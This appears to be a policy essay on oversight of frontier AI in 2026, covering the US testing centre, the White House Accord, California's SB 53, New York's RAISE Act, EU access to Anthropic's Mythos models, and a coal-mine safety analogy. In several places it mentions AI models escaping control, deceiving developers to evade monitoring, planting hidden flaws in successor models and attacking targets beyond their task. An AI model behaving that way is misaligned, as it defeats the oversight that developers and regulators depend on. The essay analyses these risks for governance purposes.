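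Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Transformer, the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and the centre again played only a small part. The request shows how much influence a voluntary arrangement can have when officials have just shut down a competitor's product, but we can infer little from it about what the centre could achieve on its own.

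Anthropic objected to the procedure. In its statement of 12 June, it said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases, since every safeguard in use has some weakness of this kind. Democrats on the House committee made the related complaint that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to all of them. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

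### The framework of August 2026

The June order required federal agencies to turn its scheme into a working framework. They finished by the deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The voluntary tests, done before a model reaches the wider public, measure how well it can hack. A White House official said talks on the next steps had begun.

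The public has learned little more than that. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration's Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined in a letter to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

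Outsiders therefore cannot tell what happens when a model does badly. The framework might commit a developer to discussing the result, to delaying the launch or to nothing. The centre's place in the framework is also unclear. Some officials complained in June that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In October a Reuters report carried by CNA said only that the centre "plays a role".

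### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and the administration responded with another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out what the companies agreed to:

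- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of the team and the auditor.

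Under these terms, the company's staff and auditor report their findings to the company's own board. None of the four commitments gives the US centre anything to receive or test. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing still has if companies are to evaluate themselves and hire their own auditors.

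Part of the answer may come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the Force was considering how government could check companies' safety claims independently. According to MeriTalk, he said officials would not simply "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

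iDNES.cz (2026) reported that, at a December meeting with US officials, developers committed to setting up their internal teams and hiring external auditors by the end of the year. The board committees are due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess how well each company has kept to the Accord. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they do not give any public body a right to see what the auditors find.

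In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 12 October CNA reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

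The move could increase the centre's influence. Its main weakness in the Fable case was that decision-makers had little reason to listen to it. Some supporters expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that the White House could change or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. Either could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell which without published reports.

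### Secrecy or publication

The centre stopped issuing public reports in June 2026, shortly after Trump signed the order. Cairncross and other officials told it to halt publication while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times. The framework was finished in August, which should have weakened that reason considerably, and members of Congress began asking about the halt that month. Publication had not resumed by November.

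Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security. The administration has not published a full defence of the secrecy, but the security argument is easy to infer. A detailed report on which attacks a model can complete would also show criminals and foreign governments what to use it for. A developer that knew the exact benchmarks could train its model to score just below the threshold. Liu accepts much of this argument. She proposes bringing in outside assessors but keeping the benchmarks classified and leaving the final decision to government officials with security clearances.

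Another argument for secrecy, which the UK institute partly relies on, is that developers will be more candid with a body that keeps quiet. The American record supports this argument less. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre while it published, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026, before the reports stopped. In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies may have accepted publication because it was selective, but there is no sign that the public reports drove them away.

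Those who want publication are mostly concerned with independence and accountability. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to carry out such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines its effects on consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions. Devin Lynch, a former official in the National Cyber Director's office, argued in May on technical grounds that the centre should publish what it is testing for, because a test of a model's abilities is only as good as its assumptions about attackers.

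In the Fable case, both sides have relied on the centre's authority, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking either side's claims against what the centre's staff wrote. Kessler pointed to the centre when Congress asked who had assessed the danger. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the centre's view of the old safeguards gave little support to a suspension that the government justified by its own assessment.

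The government could publish more without revealing working attacks. The UK institute reported how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, which is far more useful to a customer or a legislator than to a hacker. The centre could do the same, and NIST could publish criteria for trusted partners, as Liu proposes. The security argument for secrecy is weakest for the August framework itself. Its benchmarks may need to stay secret, but an attacker would gain very little from the rules on who tests a model, for how long, and what follows from a bad result.

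## Confidential risk reports in California and New York, and the EU's stronger powers

Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to report to a state office, whereas the agreements with the British and American institutes are voluntary. The reports cover developers' internal use of their models, which outside testers rarely see. A company may use a model for months to write its code and help train its successors before the public hears of it. Neither state office can halt that use. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, but it has been able to use them only since August 2026.

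### How a company files under SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its filing duty applies to "large frontier developers". Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

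Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

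Suppose a company lets an unreleased model write and run code on the computers that train its next model. Its staff study whether the model could plant a hidden flaw in its successor, decide that their monitoring would probably catch it, and write up their reasoning. The company then sends a summary to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes.

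The company controls most of what the summary contains, because the law prescribes no tests or format. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing, without needing the office's consent. The duty covers only "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that seldom does one has little to summarise. The company must follow its own framework, but it decides how often that framework requires an assessment.

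### What Cal OES may do with a summary

Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The office must review the reports it receives about "critical safety incidents", but the law does not require it to review the summaries.

The rules on sharing have a similar gap. Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't say whether they may share the summaries, but the need-to-know rule gives a cautious official a good reason not to. Cal OES might therefore be unable to refer a worrying summary to an agency with more expertise or more power. The law also doesn't expressly give the attorney general, the only official who can sue under it, a right to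 see the summaries.

Cal OES must produce a yearly report on incidents, but it does not have to cover the summaries in that report. The law also gives the office no power to question the company, ask for the full assessment, test the model, require a safeguard or order a pause.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but three of the four kinds of incident require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report such an incident only if it met every part of the fourth definition.

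### What the fines punish

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaching its own framework, failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Using a dangerous model does not in itself violate SB 53. A company could tell Cal OES, accurately and on time, that a model it uses internally might well escape its control, and then keep using it. The attorney general could seek a fine only if the company's framework had promised a different response. Understating the same risk in the summary would break the law, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to be truthful. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered.

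Someone would also have to discover the false statement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When a model is used only internally, whistleblowers matter most because journalists and customers cannot try it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general may forward such an employee's warning to the legislature, but the law does not clearly permit the attorney general to forward the company's own summary of the same danger.

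### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose their assessments of internal use. The legislature changed this late in the process, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September 2025. The analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

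Lawmakers took the information away from the public and also sent more of it to an office that cannot sue, Cal OES, as the drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. In the earlier version, companies would have reported critical incidents to the attorney general, who would also have received a summary of each audit. The final law sends the incident reports to Cal OES and has no audits.

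The legislature made these documents confidential because, it said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reasoning has some merit, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help a thief, a disloyal employee or conceivably the model itself to avoid detection. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, as it has in aviation.

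But SB 53 already addresses the security problem for the documents that companies publish. Companies may redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The legislature could have applied the same rule to internal assessments, which would have protected the sensitive details while letting outsiders see, for example, whether a company had assessed its newest internal model.

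No filed summary appears to have become public. Cal OES does not state on its page about the law how many summaries it has received or from whom, and no filing is publicly known to have led a company to change how it used a model. Because the yearly report does not have to mention the summaries, the public may never learn whether they have had any effect.

### What a useful summary would contain

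Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 does not specify what information a company should give about its internal models. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards on them and the company's governance. They recommend starting with four that they think offer significant benefit at little cost or risk to the developer:

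1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the models the public can use?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is probably the most useful to an office with little technical expertise, because the answer includes a number that officials can compare over time. If human experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 30% two quarters later, an official would know to ask about the drop without understanding the model. The answer to the first question would record what the company planned to do before anything went wrong. Anthropic has already disclosed a similar plan, a 24-hour period of stress-testing before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview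 widely.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Under SB 53's default schedule, a company could start using a much more capable model the day after it filed a report, and Cal OES might not learn of it for three months. One weakness of their proposal is that companies would judge which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues also expect that frequent changes could tempt developers to rush their reports.

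They concede that a reader cannot verify a summary without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their public frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later hold against them. This argument is more persuasive for a public framework than for a confidential summary. A record deters a company only if somebody may later compare it with what happened, and under SB 53 very few people will be able to do so.

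Outside access gives a better check, and some companies have allowed it even though SB 53 did not require them to. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

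### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations brought it closer to California's law. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and both require confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. But New York's law gives the recipient, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, more to work with than California's does.

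| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to |
| Passing summaries to other agencies | The law does not mention it | At the office's discretion; it must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
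| Yearly public information | Anonymised incidents, from 2027 | Anonymised incidents, other relevant safety information and proposed changes to the law, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The most important difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office share a summary with "other governmental entities", which could presumably include the US testing centre. Officials could then get help with technical claims they did not understand. The office could also send the attorney general a summary that seemed to contradict the company's public framework. But the attorney general's grounds for a fine are nearly the same as in California, so a company that honestly reported a grave risk would still not violate the act by taking that risk.

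New York's office can also write rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these may include additional reporting or publication requirements. Under such rules, the office could require every company to answer the four priority questions, which would make their summaries comparable. The office should also be able to afford some expertise, because large developers must pay its operating costs.

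In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what the model can do, so this rule does not let the office stop a model on safety grounds. If a company fails to file, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

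### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, also covers internal use. It requires each model report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock et al.). But the Code, like SB 53, does not specify what details to give.

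The AI Office can do much more with a report than either state can. It can have a model taken off the EU market through the European Commission. It can also evaluate a model itself, either when the company's documents don't show whether it complies or to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can order the company to reduce a serious risk and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

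These powers are still not a licensing system, since a company needs no approval before it releases a model. They are also aimed at models placed on the EU market, so they may not reach a model that a Californian company uses only internally. Cal OES may receive a summary about such a model and be unable to act on it, while the AI Office may have no clear authority to request information.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos Preview

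If developers are warier of a body that can block a launch, we would expect them to give the AI Office access later than its British and American counterparts. The EU was indeed the last of the three to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026.

The UK institute tested the model before its launch. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the institute had published its assessment and that, according to the UK's AI minister, the government had already acted on the findings. Anthropic also worked with the US government on testing, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, although the report does not say whether the US centre took part. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but The Decoder got no answer when it asked whether the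 office had access to Mythos. The Commission later said it had tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for the model. Anthropic then offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which advises on security and has no power over releases. The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. In June, US export controls on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, complicated the talks.

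ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

| Body | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tested before launch | Tested the public version, Fable 5, before launch | No access before launch |
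| US government | Worked with Anthropic on testing | Tested Fable 5 before launch | US bodies reportedly had access |
| ENISA | Offered in late May; no access reported | Access by 10 September | No access as of 10 September |
| EU AI Office | No access reported | No access reported | No access reported |

This order is weak evidence that the AI Office's powers deterred Anthropic from sharing with it. The office could not enforce the AI Act until August, months after Anthropic had left it out, although Anthropic knew that the powers were coming. OpenAI faced the same law, but it was sharing its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office during the weeks when the Commission could not get Mythos. The prospect of regulation did not stop OpenAI from sharing, though it shared the model as part of a plan to help Europe defend itself, which does not prove that it would submit a model for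 a decision on its release.

Institutes that cannot suspend deployment are not guaranteed access either. Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before its launch, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get the model, and the decision raised fears of growing protectionism among US developers. Throughout 2026, access to the Mythos models seems to have depended more on American security policy and existing working relationships than on the recipient's legal powers.

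It is also unclear whether the new powers helped the EU. In the spring a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once enforcement began in August the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA had access less than six weeks after enforcement began, possibly in response to that pressure. But Washington had also lifted its export controls by then, and negotiations had been under way since May. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and there is no public sign that the Commission made a formal demand under the AI Act. The first chance to use the powers before a Mythos launch was with Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, a month after they took effect,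 without any reported test by an EU body.

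## American coal mines, where federal inspectors could report but not close

The AI institutes are only a few years old, so it is too early to tell whether reporting findings makes an industry safer when inspectors cannot suspend operations. American coal mining has a longer record. From 1941 to 1952, federal inspectors could enter coal mines and publish what they found, but they had no legal power to close them. The industry's overall death rates are more favourable to this arrangement than the 1947 explosion at Centralia, Illinois, which killed 111 men after years of warnings and makes the arrangement look worthless.

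### From advice to closure orders, 1910 to 1969

In 1907, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 361 miners. Legends of America credits the public outcry with moving Congress to create the US Bureau of Mines in 1910. The Bureau could study explosions and help with rescues, but its staff had no right to inspect a mine, and regulation stayed with the states.

After a year of bad explosions, a federal Act that took effect on 1 October 1941 allowed inspectors to enter coal mines and report on them, but not to require operators to comply. The Russell Sage Foundation's 1942 study *Preventing Fatal Explosions Coal Mines* opens with accounts of six recent explosions. After the explosion at the Centralia No. 5 mine, Congress passed a federal safety code, but the law had no enforcement provisions and expired in a year, as US Deadly Events' *blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal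 Mine* notes.

In December 1951 an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine, also in Illinois, killed 119 men. A man who inspected the mine shortly before the explosion found several hazards. He told a worker that day to expect "the worst explosion here we've ever seen", according to a newspaper report quoted in Invention & Technology's *Safety First, At Last*.

The following year, Congress let federal inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. But the 1952 Act exempted the smallest mines, and inspectors could act only on conditions that might lead to a "disaster", which meant an accident that killed five or more people, according to The New York Review of Books. Many miners died one or a few at a time, often in roof falls, and federal inspectors had no power to prevent those deaths.

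Congress strengthened the law in 1966 and then replaced it after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men in 1968. The 1969 Act, which took effect in March 1970, was the first to set meaningful underground safety standards and fines, according to IRE, an association of investigative reporters.

### Five years of warnings at Centralia No. 5

Airborne coal dust explodes if ignited, and the blast stirs up more dust, which carries the flame through the mine. The standard defence is rock dusting, or covering the coal dust with powdered stone that will not burn. It takes time and money, and the coal company did little of it at Centralia.

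The state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, reported the dust repeatedly from the early 1940s. The journalist John Bartlow Martin later traced what happened to Scanlan's reports for a long Harper's article, *The blast in Centralia no. 5* (1948). He found that the director of the state mines department, Robert Medill, had not seen the first thirteen (Boomhower, 2018, *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster*). Medill's deputy handled them, read some, and sent the company form letters agreeing with Scanlan. The company did not reply. Federal inspectors arrived in 1942, found the same violations and made the same recommendations, which the company also ignored.

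On 3 March 1946 four officials of the miners' local union wrote to Governor Dwight Green. They praised Scanlan, complained about his superiors and asked Green to make the department enforce the law before there was a dust explosion. "This is a plea to you, to please save our lives," they wrote, in a letter quoted by the Illinois Times. After the disaster, Green said an investigating committee had told him the complaint "sounds a good deal worse than it really is".

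The federal government had taken over the country's soft coal mines during a strike in 1946, leaving company managers to run them day to day. Interior Secretary Julius Krug was therefore the federal administrator of the mine at Centralia, and his department included the Bureau of Mines.

| Who had the warnings | What they could do | What they did before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The Centralia Coal Company | Remove the dust, spread rock dust, blast more safely | Rock-dusted some main tunnels and left most of the danger in place |
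| Medill's state department | Close the mine | Forwarded the findings with form letters |
| Governor Green | Order the department to enforce the law | Had the miners' complaint investigated |
| US Bureau of Mines | Report and recommend | Repeated its findings from 1942 onwards |
| Interior Secretary Krug | Close the mine as its federal administrator | Left it open |
| The miners | Refuse to work, and lose their pay | Appealed to the governor |

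State and federal inspectors recommended improvements again about a week before the explosion. An officer of the company said afterwards that it had been working on the recommendations but could not finish everything in a few days.

At 3:26pm on 25 March 1947, with 142 men underground, the day's last blasting set off a coal dust explosion. The Bureau's investigators blamed an explosive charge that was badly placed or plugged with coal dust, according to the summary in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*. Burns and the force of the blast killed 65 men, and poisonous gas killed another 46. Three of the four men who had signed the letter were among the dead.

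The investigators also recorded that the explosion ran through every room in use, none of which the company had rock-dusted, and died down when it reached the treated tunnels. Rock-dusting, the inspectors' remedy, worked where the company had applied it. Both the dust and the blasting method violated state law and the federal code then in force.

### Why nobody closed the mine

After the explosion, Scanlan told reporters that he had begged Medill to close the mine and had predicted that an explosion would sweep through all of it. He said Medill had answered, "We'll just have to take that chance." Medill said that he could not remember the conversation, and that Scanlan could legally have closed the mine himself without asking anyone. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Last of 111 Miners' Bodies Found, Are Being Removed* reports both accounts.

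Medill and Scanlan each had an obvious reason to blame the other, but they agreed on much. Medill accepted that inspectors had the power to close mines only "theoretically", because in practice they consulted him first. He had told them to close mines if they had to, but to try to settle their differences with the operators before doing so. Scanlan said he feared for his job and would have closed the mine half a dozen times if he had had proper civil service protection.

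He had some grounds for that fear. On 19 March, six days before the explosion, the Post-Dispatch had revealed that state inspectors in Medill's department were collecting campaign money for the governor's party from the mine owners they regulated. Scanlan had refused to take part. He believed that Medill kept the mine open as a favour to its operator, though nobody has proved this.

The federal inspectors could not close mines, but their department could. John L. Lewis, president of the miners' union, told Congress that an inspection report from the previous November had reached Krug. In testimony excerpted in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*, he complained that Krug had now shut 518 unsafe mines, nine days after the deaths at Centralia. Lewis was a fierce opponent of Krug and had accused him of criminal negligence, so his account of who knew what deserves some caution, though the closures are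 harder to dispute. Within four days of the explosion, Governor Green had also ordered all Illinois mines that were breaking safety rules to close.

At Centralia, a state inspector, a governor and a cabinet secretary all had some authority to stop work at the mine, and none of them used it in time, so the case is a poor example of what happens when nobody can stop a dangerous operation. Giving an AI institute the power to suspend deployment would not by itself ensure that the institute used it. Its staff would also need protection from dismissal, which matters in the US, where the White House forced out a director of the national testing centre after four days.

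Pressure to keep producing coal also weighed against closing the mine. The company argued that meeting the inspectors' demands would take too much time and money, and that it had a patriotic duty to keep the mine running at full capacity. The miners also had a financial reason to keep working underground. One young miner in the area told Martin that he earned $13.05 a day, while the railroads, the only other employer nearby, paid $8 or $9.

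Scanlan thought that newspapers and radio stations could probably have prevented the disaster if they had reported on conditions in the mines beforehand. Medill had told Scanlan to shorten his reports, and worried that they would frighten miners who could not read English well. In 1947 an employee let Martin see the department's files, wrongly believing that the investigations had already published everything. Green, who had received the warnings, lost the next election, and Boomhower writes that Martin's article played a major role in his defeat.

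### Did the 1941 Act save lives?

Centralia raises the question of whether inspectors who can only report achieve anything. *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (Lewis-Beck and Alford, 1980) tested this on the whole industry with a multiple interrupted time-series analysis. This method follows the death rate over many years, estimates where it was heading before a law took effect, and checks whether it then dropped or began to fall faster. "Multiple" means that the analysis covers several laws at once, which makes it less likely to credit a later law with the effect of an earlier one.

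They found that the 1941 Act, which only let federal inspectors report, significantly reduced the rate at which miners died relative to the existing trend, as did the 1969 Act. They did not credit the 1952 Act, the first to let federal inspectors order miners out, with a significant reduction.

A national time series cannot fully establish that surprising result. The law applied everywhere from the same date, so there was no comparison group of similar American mines without inspectors. Other changes in the early 1940s could have produced some of the fall.

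The war, the most obvious other influence on the death rate, probably raised it. The US entered the war about two months after the Act took effect, and mines were under pressure to dig more coal while replacing experienced men who had left for the armed forces. If the death rate fell despite this, the Act may have done more good than the figures suggest.

Mechanisation explains the timing less well than one might expect. Machines can reduce the number of men exposed to danger at the coal face, but they had been spreading gradually before 1941, so their effect should already appear in the earlier trend. The Russell Sage Foundation study discussed mechanical mining in its chapter on the lessons of the 1940 explosions, so machines also brought dangers. Roof bolting, which pins together the layers of rock above a tunnel, came too late to explain the timing. Coal Age's *Safety Gains Marred by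 Massive Fire and Explosion in 1968* (2012) associates it with the safety gains of the 1960s.

Union strength is harder to rule out. The miners' union and the operators made a new contract, the Appalachian Agreement, in 1941, and the Russell Sage Foundation study counted it among the arrangements for safety. A strong union could have reduced deaths without Congress. It could also have made federal reports more effective, because a local union with an inspector's findings could press the company to act on them. In that case the law and the union would both have helped reduce deaths, and reporting alone might have done much less in non-union mines.

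Another problem is that Congress passed the 1941 Act after an unusually deadly year, and deaths usually fall after such a year with or without a new law. Using data from many years reduces this problem but does not remove it. Field experiments that assign inspections at random avoid it, but nobody ran one in the mines of the 1940s.

Later studies broadly agree that the 1952 Act did little. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1976) found that the Act had no effect on injuries. *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) found that the death rate of underground miners did not decline from 1950 to 1969. The Act's narrow scope is the most likely reason, since inspectors could order men out to prevent another disaster like Centralia but not to prevent ordinary roof falls.

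Studies disagree about whether the 1969 Act reduced deaths. Henderson found no effect on fatal injuries and argued that the law mainly raised costs and drove out small, mostly non-union mines. His comparison of death rates ended in 1973, less than four years after the Act took effect. Weeks and Fox had data for the whole decade and found a significant decline from 1970 to 1980, followed by an increase in the early 1980s as rules loosened and the number of inspectors fell. Their result is more persuasive because it covers a longer period and because deaths rose again when enforcement weakened. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, modeled data from 535 mines between 1973 and 1975, when inspectors had real powers, and estimated that 25% more inspections would have produced 13% fewer fatal accidents.

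These studies suggest that reporting without enforcement probably saved some lives in coal mining, and that broad rules with penalties saved more. The evidence for reporting alone, under the 1941 Act, is weaker because it rests mostly on one study of a turbulent period.

The 1941 Act may have made mines safer on average even though it did not prevent the Centralia disaster. Some operators presumably did not know how dangerous their mines were, or were willing to fix a hazard once an inspector described it, so other mines could have improved while Centralia did not. Full compliance was rare. Lewis told Congress in 1947 that, according to the Bureau's director, only two mines complied with the federal code. But a mine that violated the code could still have fixed its worst hazard.

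The UK AI Security Institute has a similar record. It has helped willing companies fix many flaws, but no company is known to have held back a product at its request. A body that can only report may reduce the average danger quite well and still fail to stop the most dangerous operator. That is a serious weakness if most of the expected harm comes from a few catastrophes, as many people believe it does with AI.

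### How the mines differ from AI testing

Government inspectors produced the findings at Centralia, and nobody required the company to measure its own dust and report the results. The case therefore shows how a company treated outside criticism, but it is weak evidence about whether a company that reports a danger itself is more likely to act on it. A developer that hands over a bad test result has at least acknowledged that the result exists, which the Centralia company never had to do.

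After 1941, federal inspectors could enter a mine without the owner's consent, whereas the British and American AI institutes need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model. If the 1941 Act did save lives, the right of entry may have been an important reason, in which case the Act's success would be weaker evidence about voluntary testing.

Coal was the easier case in other ways. Inspectors could see the dust, state law already prohibited the conditions they described, and everyone in the industry knew the remedy. An AI evaluator who finds that a model can carry out a cyberattack usually has no agreed limit to cite and may have no complete fix to offer. The miners also understood the danger well enough to ask for the right remedy a year in advance. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm have no contact with the company that built it and would be unlikely to know that an institute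 had found anything wrong.

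## Nuclear weapons plants and the safety board that must be answered

The Centralia Coal Company could leave inspectors' reports unanswered, and did for years. Congress denied the Secretary of Energy that option when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. The Board advises the Secretary on safety at the plants and laboratories that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. It cannot order them to stop work, but the Secretary must answer its formal recommendations publicly, in writing and by a deadline.

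The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons sites, hires contractors to run them and regulates their safety itself. During the Cold War it put production first. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led lawmakers to doubt that the department could keep the sites safe without outside oversight. The Board, which provides that oversight, has about 110 staff and covers roughly 100 facilities at ten sites.

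### What the Board can demand

The President nominates and the Senate confirms nuclear safety experts to the Board's five seats. Under DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the department must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. That includes the operators' own safety analyses, the nearest equivalent here to an AI developer's internal evaluations. The Board can also issue subpoenas, require reports from the Secretary and station staff at the sites. It has inspectors at five sites and publishes their weekly reports online. Contractors, by contrast, must cooperate only as far as their contracts provide or they consent.

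A formal recommendation goes through these steps:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft, with its findings and data, for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Board sends the final recommendation and publishes it | No fixed limit |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it in writing and publishes the reply | 45 days from publication; the Board can allow 45 more |
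| If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board reaffirms or revises it; the Secretary then makes a final decision and gives the reasons to the public and Congress | 30 days from the Board's notice |
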